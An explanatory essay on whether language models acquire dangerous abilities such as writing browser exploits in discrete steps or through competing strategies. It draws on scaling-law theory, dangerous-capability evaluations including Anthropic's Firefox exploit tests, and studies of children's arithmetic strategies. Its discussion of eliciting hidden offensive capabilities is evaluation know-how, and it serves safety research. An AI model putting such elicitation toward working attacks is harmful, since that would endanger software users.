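# Are dangerous AI capabilities acquired in discrete steps or through overlapping, competing strategies?

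## The question, and what a reader needs to follow it

Engineers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI coding agents, rather than programming each ability, and they often find out what a model can do only by testing it afterwards. Some abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, could contribute to severe harm, and researchers disagree about how models acquire them. One view is that a model acquires separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks at any moment. The other is that a model has several methods for the same task at once, some better than others, and improves mostly by using the better ones more often.

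Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can turn a known flaw in a web browser into a working attack, and the model succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts. The model may lack the skill and have succeeded by luck, or by a weak substitute such as reusing an old attack that occasionally fits. Or it may have a method that works but rarely use it.

These two readings lead to different forecasts. If the skill is missing, the rate may stay near 2% for several more models and then jump when one of them learns the skill, so the 2% is a poor guide to the future. If the model already has a working method, further training that rewards success, or just a better prompt, could raise the rate, and the 2% is an early point on a curve that the developer can track.

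They also call for different tests. A model's overall success rate is a weighted sum of its methods' success rates, where each weight is the share of attempts that use that method. If a model uses a sound method in only 4 of 100 attempts, and the method works half the time, the result is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%. Telling the model to use that method every time would raise the rate to 50%. A model whose only method is a weak substitute that works 2% of the time gets the same score, but no such instruction would help it much. Repeating the hundred attempts would only make the 2% estimate more precise. To tell the cases apart, the tester has to read the transcripts, sort them by method, and try steering the model toward the methods that worked.

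Something close to this happened in early 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser and asked the same model to write attacks exploiting them. Several hundred runs, costing about $4,000, produced two working exploits. Both were crude and worked only in a test environment where the researchers had removed some of the browser's defences. A month later Anthropic described a newer model, Mythos Preview, as "in a different league". It succeeded 181 times in the same test, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, and another 29 runs got as far as controlling the processor's registers. Mythos Preview may have had a skill that Opus 4.6 lacked, or it may have used a method that Opus 4.6 already had, but far more often and more competently. These totals are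 consistent with both explanations.

### Training, loss and scale

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set most of them in *pretraining*. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. Pretraining takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts.

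*Training loss* is the error that this process reduces. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, one eighth gives 3 bits, and a probability of 1 gives zero. Researchers average this loss over many tokens. To compare models, they usually measure it on text kept out of training, which gives the *test loss*.

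*Model scale* refers to the number of parameters and the amount of training data and computation. A *scaling law* is a regular relation between scale and average loss. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured one on Pythia, a family of openly available models. Loss fell in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.083, so ten times as many parameters cut it by about 17%. (The estimate excludes the largest of the seven models, which did not fit the trend.) But an average can fall smoothly even when its components do not. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Ganguli and colleagues in which overall loss declined predictably while scores on individual language tasks often jumped.

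Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training. Testing a series of them shows how an ability developed within one training run. Without checkpoints, an outsider sees only the finished models, sometimes many months apart.

*Reinforcement learning* usually follows pretraining. The model produces attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make better-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can often score attempts by checking the answer or running the code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since the start of 2025, improvements have come increasingly from this later stage and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. This matters for the present question because reinforcement learning works on attempts the model already makes,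 so it cannot reward a method that never appears in them.

### Success rates, capabilities and propensities

The *success rate*, p, is the share of attempts that succeed. Someone with bad intentions may not care much about p, since one success can be enough. The measure that fits this situation is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p, then

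pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p) is the chance that one attempt fails and its k-th power is the chance that all of them do. With p = 0.02, five attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, 35 attempts give slightly better than even odds, and 100 attempts give 87%. Safety testers use the measure in practice: the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records pass@5 results among a developer's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. How much comfort a low p gives depends on whether the user can recognise a success and retry cheaply. An exploit either runs or it doesn't. A faulty laboratory protocol may take weeks to reveal itself.

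The formula's estimates can be imprecise. Two successes in 100 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 7% for the true success rate, so pass@100 could be anywhere from roughly 21% to over 99%. A model with a true rate of 2% will fail all 100 attempts about 13% of the time. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says more generally that evaluations can usually show that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

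Averages across tasks can also mislead, because models with different abilities can have the same average. Suppose a model scores 2% on a set of 100 tasks. It might have a 2% chance of solving each one, in which case a hundred tries per task would solve about 87 of them. Or it might always solve two of the tasks and never solve the other 98, in which case more tries wouldn't help.

A model's *capability* is what it can do when given good prompts, suitable tools and enough attempts. *Elicitation* is the work of getting that best performance out of it. A *dangerous capability* is one that could contribute to severe harm, such as exploiting software flaws or automating AI research without oversight. *Propensity* is how often a system does something it is able to do, in given conditions. For example, a model may be able to write malicious code but almost always refuse to. The European Union's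 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, lists capabilities and propensities separately. The capability list includes offensive cyber capabilities and the automation of AI research, while the propensity list includes misalignment with human intent and a tendency to produce false information.

The same list of propensities includes "lack of performance reliability", which shows that the boundary between capability and propensity can be unclear. A 2% success rate could reflect a weak capability, or a strong one that the model rarely exercises. We can't tell which from the raw rate alone, because it depends on both what the model is able to do and how often it does it.

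### What "emergent" meant in 2022

Much of the debate about sudden abilities goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays close to random guessing up to some threshold and then climbs well above it. Extrapolating from the smaller models would therefore not have predicted the larger models' performance.

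Three-digit addition became the standard example. Wei and colleagues placed the jump for GPT-3, OpenAI's model family from 2020, at 13 billion parameters. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Most of the rise therefore came after 13 billion, and Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* describes the curve as flat up to that size. Whether 8% is the end of the flat stretch or the start of the climb is partly a matter of taste, but it is too high a score for guessing, since three-digit sums have well over a thousand possible answers. The 13-billion model had some ability at this harmless task but, as with the model that succeeded twice in a hundred attempts, we can't tell from the score alone what that ability was.

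Wei and colleagues added that the threshold for an ability is not fixed, and that better training data, for example, could lower it. Other researchers later argued that some of the abruptness is an artefact of scoring answers as simply right or wrong. Krakauer and colleagues object to how the word "emergence" is used. They argue that in physics and the study of complex systems, it means that a system has come to allow a new and simpler description, and that this change need not be abrupt.

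### Two pictures of how abilities arrive

Michaud and colleagues set out the *discrete-skill picture*, in which knowledge and skill come in indivisible units, or *quanta*, that a model has either learned or not. Scaling adds more quanta, roughly in order of how often each one helps predict the training data, and averaging over many of these small steps produces the smooth scaling law. On this view, a hazardous ability that depends on a single quantum is absent until the model learns that quantum. An ability that depends on several quanta can improve in several discrete steps.

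The *overlapping-strategies picture* comes from psychology. Robert Siegler found that a child commonly uses several methods, or *strategies*, for the same kind of problem during the same period. On this picture, a language model adding two numbers would sometimes recall a memorised answer, sometimes make a rough estimate, and sometimes add digit by digit, carrying where needed. The better strategy may exist long before it becomes the most used. Progress is then mostly a change in how often the model uses each strategy, and a low success rate may be the first visible sign of one that will later dominate.

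### Three meanings of "sudden"

People who call an ability sudden can mean quite different things, and evidence for one is often passed off as evidence for another.

Sometimes they mean a jump in ability between models of different sizes, as with addition in GPT-3. Each model has its own training run, and the sizes can be far apart. GPT-3 had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so nobody could see what happened between those sizes.

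Others mean a jump within one training run, visible across checkpoints. Michaud and colleagues cite a finding by Olsson and colleagues that "induction heads", small circuits that help a model continue a repeated pattern, form in a distinct transition during training. Even the technical term "emergent capabilities" is used in different senses. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* ties it to surprises "during training", whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes.

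Sometimes the claim is that a single finished model's behaviour is all or nothing, meaning that if it is given the same task a hundred times, it succeeds nearly always or nearly never. This is separate from how abilities change over time or with scale. A model can succeed far more often than a smaller model in the same family, which is a jump with scale, and still fail 60 attempts in 100.

This last sense bears most directly on the two pictures, because coexisting strategies would produce mixed results. But mixed results don't prove that strategies coexist. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model with only one method can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The tester has to check whether the attempts differ in method as well as in outcome.

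A steep curve alone doesn't show whether a model acquired a capability in a discrete step or through competing strategies. For example, a model might have a good method and a poor one, and at first choose the good one once in 100 attempts. If the odds of that choice double at regular intervals in training, the model will use the good method a little over half the time after seven doublings and about 99 times in 100 after thirteen. A tester with a checkpoint from every interval would see a smooth S-shaped rise, but one with only the first and last checkpoints would see 1% become 99% and report a leap, although the model had the good method all along.

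A smooth curve doesn't settle the question either, since discrete skills could produce one. Michaud and colleagues found that loss on most individual tokens in real text improved at several scales rather than dropping once. Their explanation is that most predictions draw on several discrete skills, or quanta, which models acquire at different sizes.

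## The theory that scaling adds discrete skills

The discrete-skill picture is attractive mainly because a short calculation shows how discrete steps can produce a smooth scaling curve. Michaud and colleagues published this picture in 2023 as the *quantization model*, a name that recalls Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete packets. Researchers still use it. For example, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a paper by the developers of a language model, uses it to explain why an architecture that can solve more kinds of artificial problem should also gain more from scale on ordinary text.

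### The premises

The first premise is that predicting text breaks down into discrete skills, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. One might retrieve a fact and another carry out an algorithm. A model's performance depends only on which quanta it has learned.

The second is that some quanta help more than others, and that a well-trained network learns the most helpful ones first. This is a strong claim because it implies that all networks learn quanta in the same order, and that a large network differs from a small one only in how many it has learned. That number, n, is then enough to describe the whole model.

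The third premise concerns use frequency, the share of the training data on which a quantum helps prediction. Michaud and colleagues assume that it falls off as a power law. For the k-th quantum on the list,

p_k = k^−(a+1) / ζ(a+1)

where a is a positive number and ζ(a+1) is a constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. If a = 0.5, the constant is about 2.61. The first quantum then helps with 38% of tokens, the 1,000th with one token in about 83,000, and the 10,000th with one in 2.6 million. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law, which makes the assumption plausible, although a word is not a skill.

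The calculation also requires the simplifying assumption that each token depends on at most one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens *monogenic*, after traits like cystic fibrosis that depend on a single gene.

### From skills to a scaling law

Suppose that a token costs the model a loss of H while it lacks the relevant quantum, and a lower loss of F once it has learned it. After n quanta, the average loss is

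L_n = F + (H − F) × (share of tokens whose quantum is still missing)

The missing share is the sum of p_k over every k greater than n. For large n, an integral is a good approximation to that sum:

missing share ≈ n^−a / (a × ζ(a+1))

Adding up the tail raises the exponent by one, from −(a+1) to −a, so the loss above F falls in proportion to n^−a, a power law. With a = 0.5, a model that has learned 1,000 quanta still lacks the one it needs on about 2.4% of tokens, compared with about 0.8% for a model that has learned 10,000.

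The loss curve looks smooth because the steps are tiny. When the model learns its 10,000th quantum, its loss improves on only one token in 2.6 million. That change would be too small to notice in the average loss, even if the quantum were the last one the model needed for a dangerous capability.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that every token has the same H and F. Michaud and colleagues also worked through a case in which rarer quanta have a higher initial loss, and they still found a power law, with a small logarithmic correction.

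Engineers choose model size and the amount of data, not n, so the theory needs two more assumptions to connect it to anything they can measure. For size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for N/C quanta, and its excess loss falls as N^−a.

For data, they assume that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains some threshold number of relevant examples, τ. A set of D examples contains about D × p_k that are relevant to quantum k. The last quantum learned is the one for which D × p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^−(a+1), solving for n gives

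n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(a+1))

and putting this into n^−a shows that excess loss falls as D^−(a/(a+1)).

The data exponent, a/(a+1), is always smaller than the size exponent, a. A rare skill takes up no more room in the network than a common one, but a developer has to collect much more text to find τ examples of it. Repeated passes over the same text are no substitute for new text because they create no new rare skills, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out in its own version of the derivation. If the model sees each example only once, the same exponent follows from assuming instead that the number of training steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k.

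With a = 0.5 again, a network that needs 1,000 relevant examples per skill learns the 1,000th skill after about 8 × 10^7 examples in total, because only one in 83,000 is relevant to that skill. The 10,000th skill takes about 2.6 × 10^9 examples. A skill ten times further down the list therefore needs about 32 times the data (10^1.5), and the extra data cuts the excess loss by a factor of only about three.

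### Where the power law comes from

Almost all the work in this derivation is done by the third premise. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already obtained the same data exponent from a learner with no skills at all. It memorises labelled items, answers correctly if it has seen an item before, and otherwise makes an error. If item i turns up with probability θ_i, the expected error after D items is

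Σ θ_i × (1 − θ_i)^D

That is the sum, over all items, of the chance that item i comes next times the chance that it never came before. When the probabilities follow Zipf's law with exponent a+1, the sum falls as D^−(a/(a+1)). When there is a fixed number m of equally common items, it falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−D/m).

Hutter's learner is the special case in which one example is enough (τ = 1). Its learning curve is noisy because a single chance example can determine what it learns, and Michaud and colleagues note that a larger threshold smooths the curve. The review *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) treats the two theories as independent derivations of the same result, which holds for any learner that masters situations whose frequencies follow a Zipf-like distribution.

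Hutter also showed that the error still follows a power law, with an exponent of 1, if frequencies fall exponentially with rank, which is much faster than Zipf's law. Because such different frequency distributions both produce power laws, a power law in the loss is by itself poor evidence for discrete skills. The size of the exponents and the relation between them are more informative.

### A rule for forecasting

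If the premises hold, they give a simple estimate of when a skill will arrive:

data at arrival ≈ relevant examples needed ÷ use frequency, or D ≈ τ / p

Michaud and colleagues suggested that researchers could forecast a capability by estimating how often the skill would help predict text in the training corpus. Because this frequency is a property of the text, researchers could in principle estimate it before any model had the skill.

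Suppose, for illustration, that some step in attacking a browser helps to predict one token in 100 million, and that a network needs 1,000 relevant examples to learn it. The rule predicts that the network will learn this step after 10^11 tokens. An error in either input changes the forecast by the same factor, so a tenfold overestimate of the frequency makes the forecast ten times too early. If the developer changes the training mix so that the relevant text makes up ten times as large a share, the skill should arrive with a tenth of the data.

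Most dangerous capabilities probably need more than one quantum. An ability appears abruptly if its quanta are close together on the list, because the model learns them at about the same scale, and improves gradually if they are spread out. These patterns describe prediction loss, however. An exploit that needs ten skills may fail every time until the model has learned the tenth, even though the model's predictions of exploit code have been getting better. A forecaster would then need to identify the skills the exploit requires and apply the rule to the rarest one.

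### How well the premises hold up

Michaud and colleagues call the many tokens whose loss improves at several scales *polygenic*, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes. For example, a model might predict the next word in a physics discussion using grammar, knowledge of the subject and a sense of who is speaking, and each of these might appear at a different model size.

That may well be right, but it makes the first premise very hard to test. A sharp drop counts as evidence of one quantum, a gradual decline counts as evidence of many, and no curve is left that would count against quanta. The 2023 paper is candid about this. It describes the idea that everything a model learns is discrete as probably its "riskiest assumption", and concedes that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. Even the sharp drops could be noise. Michaud and colleagues had one training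 run per model size, and they note that several runs with different random starting points would show whether the average across runs was sharp too. (More recent work by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, does find concentrated drops for individual tokens in the course of training, at similar times in separate runs.)

In a January 2026 essay, Michaud returned to the theory and worried that such additions were epicycles, like the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to planetary orbits to make their theory fit the data. Michaud also admitted that no clean experiment could falsify the hypothesis.

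Michaud and colleagues tested the third premise directly, though roughly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token they computed the gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the parameters to improve that prediction. Similar gradients suggest that the model uses the same internal mechanism for those predictions, so they grouped the tokens by gradient and treated each group as a candidate quantum. Many groups made sense. In one, for example, the tokens continued numerical sequences.

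If the theory is right, the sizes of these groups should fall off with an exponent of about −1.08, as the model-size scaling law implies. The measured exponent was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is consistent with the theory, but many other results would have been too. On an artificial task where they had set the exponent to −1.4, the method returned about −1.1. The method also treats every token as monogenic, which they consider unrealistic.

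The exponents allow a more precise test, because the theory predicts that if the size exponent is a, the data exponent is a/(a+1). DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which developers have used to split computing budgets between model size and data, reported exponents of about 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. (These are much larger than the 0.083 measured on Pythia, probably in part because the Chinchilla formula has separate terms for size, data and an irreducible remainder.) From 0.34, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, which is fairly close to the reported value. But *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a later re-analysis of the same data that found a better fit with a data exponent of 0.37. That is larger than the size exponent, whereas the theory always predicts a smaller one. Michaud's essay also treats this mismatch as evidence against the theory.

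Michaud now prefers a "weak" version of the quanta hypothesis. Some weakening is easy to justify, because the original claims both that models learn discrete units and that the frequencies of those units explain the scaling laws, and the first claim could be true even if the second is false. The evidence on exponents is against the second. A model could still acquire a hazardous skill all at once while its overall loss follows a power law for a different reason. But the evidence undermines the forecasting rule, or at least confidence in it, because the rule predicts the order and timing of learning from frequency alone.

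### When skills compete or build on one another

One way to correct the exponents is to drop the assumption that a network learns each skill independently. *Physics of Skill Learning*, which Michaud co-wrote, starts from an observation about a network learning two artificial tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long expected if learning time were inversely proportional to a task's frequency. The network made rapid progress on the rare task only after it had finished learning the common one. The paper calls this the *Domino effect*.

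The explanation is the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters. In the simplest kind, each task pushes on the parameters in proportion to its frequency and the pushes add up, so the network learns a rare task slowly. Other optimisers rescale the pushes. In an extreme case, the optimiser uses only the sign of the total push on each parameter and always moves the parameter by the same amount. The common task then determines nearly every sign. Once the network has mastered the common task, that task's push fades and the rare task determines the signs instead, with steps that are just as large. Adam, a widely used optimiser, falls somewhere between these two kinds.

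Liu and colleagues turn this into a model of competition for a limited resource. Let u_i be the part of skill i that the network has not yet learned, starting at 1. Then

du_i/dt = −η × p_i u_i / (Σ p_j u_j + N_0)

where η is a learning rate and N_0 stands for wasted effort. The numerator is the demand from skill i, and the denominator adds up the demand from all skills, so each skill progresses according to its share of the total. As the common skills approach completion, they free up capacity for the others. If the frequencies are far enough apart and nothing is wasted, skills fall one after another and each takes the same time. That limiting case is the Domino model.

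In the worked example, a skill ten times further down the list takes 32 times as long to learn under the original theory but only ten times as long under the Domino model. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task and got a result in between. Learning time was proportional to p^−0.81, which would mean about 16 times as long in the same example. On this evidence, a forecaster who used the simple rule would expect rare skills later than they arrive. Under the Domino model, the forecaster would also need to know how many skills are ahead in the queue, because a skill's own frequency matters only in determining its place.

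In the Domino model, the size and data exponents are equal, which fits the re-analysed Chinchilla values of 0.34 and 0.37 much better. Liu and colleagues don't claim that it describes scaling fully. These models preserve only part of the discrete-skill picture, because their skills are separate but no longer all-or-nothing. In the competition model with two skills, one ten times as common as the other, the network has learned about 37% of the rare skill by the time it has learned 99% of the common one. A tester at that point would find a partly learned skill, which the original theory rules out.

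Skills can also depend on one another because one is an ingredient of the next. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the Creation of Narrow AI*, name the assumption that skills are independent as one of the main limitations of the 2023 theory, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) makes the same criticism. Such dependence can strongly affect when a skill is learned. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning Curves Theory for Hierarchically Compositional Data with Power-Law Distributed Features*, describe classification data built from rules nested in L levels, somewhat as letters form words and words form phrases. If all the rules are equally common, a network needs about v × m^L examples, where v is the number of symbols and m the number of alternative rules for each, so every extra level multiplies the requirement by m. Performance follows an S-shaped curve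 around that number of examples, even though all the rules are equally common.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, offer the fullest attempt so far to build such dependence into the theory. In their account, published in September 2026, the time a network needs to acquire a quantum q is

T_q ∝ κ_q(I) / p_q

Here p_q is how often examples require the quantum, as before. The new term, κ_q(I), is the quantum's *conditional complexity*, or how hard it is to learn given the set I of quanta the network already has. They illustrate this with the function x^8. Learning it directly may be very hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to do so three times in a row.

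This means that τ, which the forecasting rule treats as constant, changes during training. If learning one skill makes another ten times easier, the model learns the second ten times sooner than a forecast made beforehand would predict, even with the same training text. Skills can also take longer than forecast. If rarer skills are also harder, so that the number of examples needed grows as the square root of a skill's rank, the skill ten times further down the list needs 100 times the data instead of 32 times. Minniti and colleagues' formula for the data exponent includes an extra term for this, which gives the theory more freedom to fit measured exponents and so makes a good fit weaker evidence for the theory.

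They tested the idea on a small language-model-style network trained on 300 numbers to write them out in words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". From saved checkpoints, they worked out which predictions improved together, and when, and found 13 candidate quanta. Three formed almost at once, and the rest formed in separate bands between roughly the 250th and the 1,500th training step. These steps are of some interest because the procedure didn't force progress over time to look like that, though it did assume that each quantum is either involved in a given prediction or not. A simplified model built from the recovered quanta chose the same next word as the original network about 85% of the time.

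Number naming is nearly ideal for this method because a short list of rules generates the right answers. Minniti and colleagues have not tried the method on natural language or large language models, and they say it is unclear how far discrete acquisition extends to complex skills that may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines. Writing a working exploit seems to be a skill of this kind.

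### Smooth scaling without discrete skills

All these variants attribute the scaling law to what a model has not yet learned. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) instead attributes it to crowding among the things a model has learned. Liu, Liu and Gore also worked on the Domino model.

A language model represents each word or concept as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's *width*. Vectors at right angles don't interfere with one another, but a model with a width of 1,000 has room for only 1,000 such vectors. If a model of that width has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, some of its vectors have to overlap. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*, and it causes some interference between features.

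Liu, Liu and Gore studied a small network that has to compress 1,000 features into 10 to 100 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled how much the features' vectors overlapped by changing one training setting. With little overlap, the network represented the most common features perfectly and ignored the rest. Its loss was then the total frequency of the ignored features, and it followed a power law only if the frequencies did. This matches the quantization model's result, with dimensions in place of skills.

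With strong overlap, the network represented many more features, or even all of them, but imperfectly. The loss now came from interference between features. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width m halves the interference. The loss therefore falls in proportion to 1/m for a broad range of feature frequencies, even if the frequencies themselves don't follow a power law. When the frequencies are very uneven, however, the exponent does depend on them.

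They then measured four families of openly available language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The token vectors in these models overlap strongly, and the squared overlaps shrink roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04), close to the predicted exponent of 1. The Chinchilla results imply an exponent of 0.88. If tokens are treated as the features, the low-overlap account wrongly predicts no decline in loss, because token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent near 1, which corresponds to a = 0. A defender of quanta can reply that skills may have different frequencies from tokens.

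On this account, a wider model represents everything a little more cleanly, and a small model already contains a less precise version of what a large one does well, so scaling doesn't need to add new skills. Improvement is gradual, but this account also differs from the overlapping-strategies theory because it doesn't involve several methods competing for the same task.

The superposition explanation also covers less than the quantization model. Liu, Liu and Gore did not study how loss changes with data or training time, and their small network has none of the layers in which a language model carries out its computations. They attribute learning skills and grammar mainly to those layers, and treat representing features as a separate source of loss. So superposition could explain much of a model's smooth scaling curve even if the model learns particular skills in steps. Their results remove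 one reason to believe in discrete skills, because the scaling law can be explained without them, but leave open whether a model acquires a given ability, such as writing an exploit, all at once.

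## Children use several methods at once

Psychologists debated a similar question about children long before language models existed. Much of the evidence came from watching children solve problems and asking them after each one how they had done it.

The traditional view of child development resembles a staircase. Jean Piaget, a Swiss psychologist whose work shaped the field in the twentieth century, described childhood as a sequence of stages, each with its own way of thinking. One of his tasks tests whether a child understands that pouring liquid into a glass of a different shape leaves the amount unchanged. *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, a 1988 paper by Siegler, summarises the traditional account, in which 5-year-olds judge by the height of the liquid alone and 7-year-olds think about the pouring itself. On this account, children use one rule at each age and then replace it with the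 next. This is even stricter than the discrete-skill picture, in which a model keeps its old skills when it learns new ones. According to KQED, an American public broadcaster, staircase-like theories still dominate how people imagine learning.

Psychologists used to think that arithmetic also developed in steps. In this view, first and second graders add small numbers by counting up from the larger one, so a child adding 3 and 6 thinks "6, 7, 8, 9". From about third grade, children remember the answer. The counting method is called the *min strategy* because the number of counts equals the smaller, or minimum, of the two numbers. If children always use it, the time they take should rise in a straight line with the smaller number.

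Researchers focused on solution times partly because children make few mistakes on such easy sums. One early study, *Some counting models for first grade performance data on simple addition facts*, found too few errors to analyse systematically. The min model fitted the times well for groups and individual children, in Europe and North America, and in standard and special education.

### Five methods behind one average

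An experiment Siegler published in 1987 showed that the min model was wrong. He timed young children's additions, as earlier studies had, but also asked the children how they had solved each problem. Averaged over all trials, the times again rose in a straight line with the smaller number, which on its own would have counted as further confirmation of the min model. But the children described five methods between them and reported the min strategy on only 36% of trials. Most children reported using at least three methods.

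Young children may not describe their own thinking accurately, so Siegler compared their reports with their solution times. On trials where a child reported using the min strategy, the min model explained 86% of the variance in solution times, a better fit than earlier studies had found. On trials where the child reported another method, it always explained less than 40%. If the children had been making up their explanations, the model's fit would not have varied so much with the method they reported.

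An invented example shows how the averages could fit a model that was wrong about most trials. Suppose a child uses the min strategy on 36% of trials, taking one second plus one second per count. On the other trials, the child uses a method that always takes four seconds. When the smaller number is 1, the average time is 0.36 × 2 + 0.64 × 4 = 3.28 seconds. When it is 2, 3 or 4, the average is 3.64, 4.00 or 4.36 seconds. These averages lie on a straight line, as the min model predicts, although the child uses another method on 64% of trials. A researcher who inferred the counting speed from the line's slope would also get 0.36 seconds per count instead of one second.

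A language model's success rate, which is also an average over its methods, can mislead in the same way.

Siegler and Campbell point out that the same child often uses one strategy and then a different one a few minutes later, so the mixture does not come just from pooling children who each have a favourite method.

### Watching a new method appear

To find out how children add a new method to the ones they already use, psychologists use *microgenetic* studies, which observe a learner trial by trial while a change is under way. *The microgenetic method* (1991), by Siegler and Crowley, lists three requirements. Researchers have to follow individual children throughout the period of change, observe them often relative to how fast they are changing, and analyse each trial closely to infer what produced the change. Comparisons between finished AI models, released months apart, usually fail the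 second requirement. The Psychologist traces the term "microgenesis" to work by Werner in the 1950s, and the thinking behind the method partly to Vygotsky.

In the late 1980s Siegler and Eric Jenkins used this approach to observe 4- and 5-year-olds discovering the min strategy. They chose children who could already add but showed no sign of knowing it. The children usually used the *sum* strategy. To add 2 and 3, a child counts out two fingers, then three more, and then counts all five from the beginning. In a quicker version, the *shortcut sum*, the child counts from 1 to 5 just once while raising the fingers. With the min strategy, the child starts at 3 and says "4, 5".

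Siegler described the study in 1988, while it was still running. The children solved seven problems a day for about 30 sessions. After each problem, the researchers asked how the child had solved it and compared the explanation with a video recording, so they could identify the exact trial on which a child first used the min strategy.

Seven children discovered the strategy of counting up from the larger number, some within the first five sessions and others between the 25th and the 30th. Some realised they had found a new, more efficient way to add. Others didn't notice, and even said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. Researchers who relied only on the children's explanations would have missed these children's discoveries.

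Siegler and Jenkins published the finished study as a book in 1989, and some details differ from the interim account. Jones and VanLehn (1991) report in *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* that the book covers eight children instead of nine, and that seven of the eight discovered the min strategy. They also describe weekly interviews of about 15 problems over 11 weeks, or roughly 165 problems per child, compared with about 210 under the interim schedule.

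The discovery of the min strategy could be dated to a single trial, but children who had discovered it kept using slower methods as well. *Two Plus Three Is Five* (Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland, 2014) plots the children's strategies in four blocks of 35 problems, and the mixture changed slowly over the first three.

Siegler and Jenkins then introduced problems such as 24 + 3 and 2 + 23, which take a lot of work to solve by counting from one but are easy with the min strategy. Within two sessions, use of the min strategy rose from 15% to 65% of the trials on which children counted. It stayed high when the researchers went back to more ordinary problems such as 7 + 4.

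In the interim account, Siegler credited the hard problems with two effects: they seemed to help some children discover the min strategy and to make others use it more. Only the second effect survived in the book. As Jones and VanLehn report, the hard problems led children who already had the min strategy to use it more often, but did not lead the remaining children to discover it. Children made the discovery on problems such as 2 + 5 and 4 + 1, and some had earlier solved the very same problem by another method. Apart from some slowing down just beforehand, little set those trials apart. (One of the six problems listed was 1 + 24, so a hard problem may have prompted one child's discovery.)

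Most of the increase came from children who already had the skill and now faced problems on which it was by far the best choice. Someone who saw only the two percentages might wrongly conclude that the children had suddenly acquired it.

The two percentages are also averages over very few children, so Siegler's warning about averages applies to them. A rise from 15% to 65% could mean that every child used the min strategy more often, or that half the children switched to it completely. Hansen and colleagues say the detailed raw data are not available.

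Lancaster University's *Microgenetic method* concludes that the changes seen in microgenetic studies appear comparable to those in longer studies but take less time. This addresses the more general worry that change under such intensive practice may not resemble ordinary development.

### A simulation of choosing between methods

Children who have several methods need some way to choose between them. Siegler and colleagues built a computer simulation in which sensible choices emerge from experience, without a separate process that deliberately supervises them. The version Siegler described in 1988 adds numbers by counting from one, by the min strategy, or by *retrieval*, which means recalling the answer.

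The simulation associates each problem with several possible answers, some of them wrong. For 2 + 1, the association with 3 has a strength of 0.80 out of a total of 1.00, so 80% of retrieval attempts produce 3. This distribution is *peaked*, while the one for 3 + 5 is *flat*, with the strength spread over several answers. The simulation also gives each method a strength based on how fast and accurate that method has been, both on the current problem and on problems in general.

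When it gets a problem, the simulation picks a method at random, with a probability proportional to its strength:

P(method i) = strength of method i / total strength of all methods

If the simulation picks a counting method, it carries that method out. If it picks retrieval, it draws an answer from the stored associations and compares the strength of that answer with a threshold called the *confidence criterion*. If the strength is above the threshold, the simulation gives the answer. Otherwise it picks a method again, and repeats this until it has an answer to give.

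A new method has no track record, so under these rules the simulation would hardly ever choose it, and the method could never build one. Siegler therefore gave new methods *novelty points*, a temporary bonus that shrinks as the simulation gains experience with the method.

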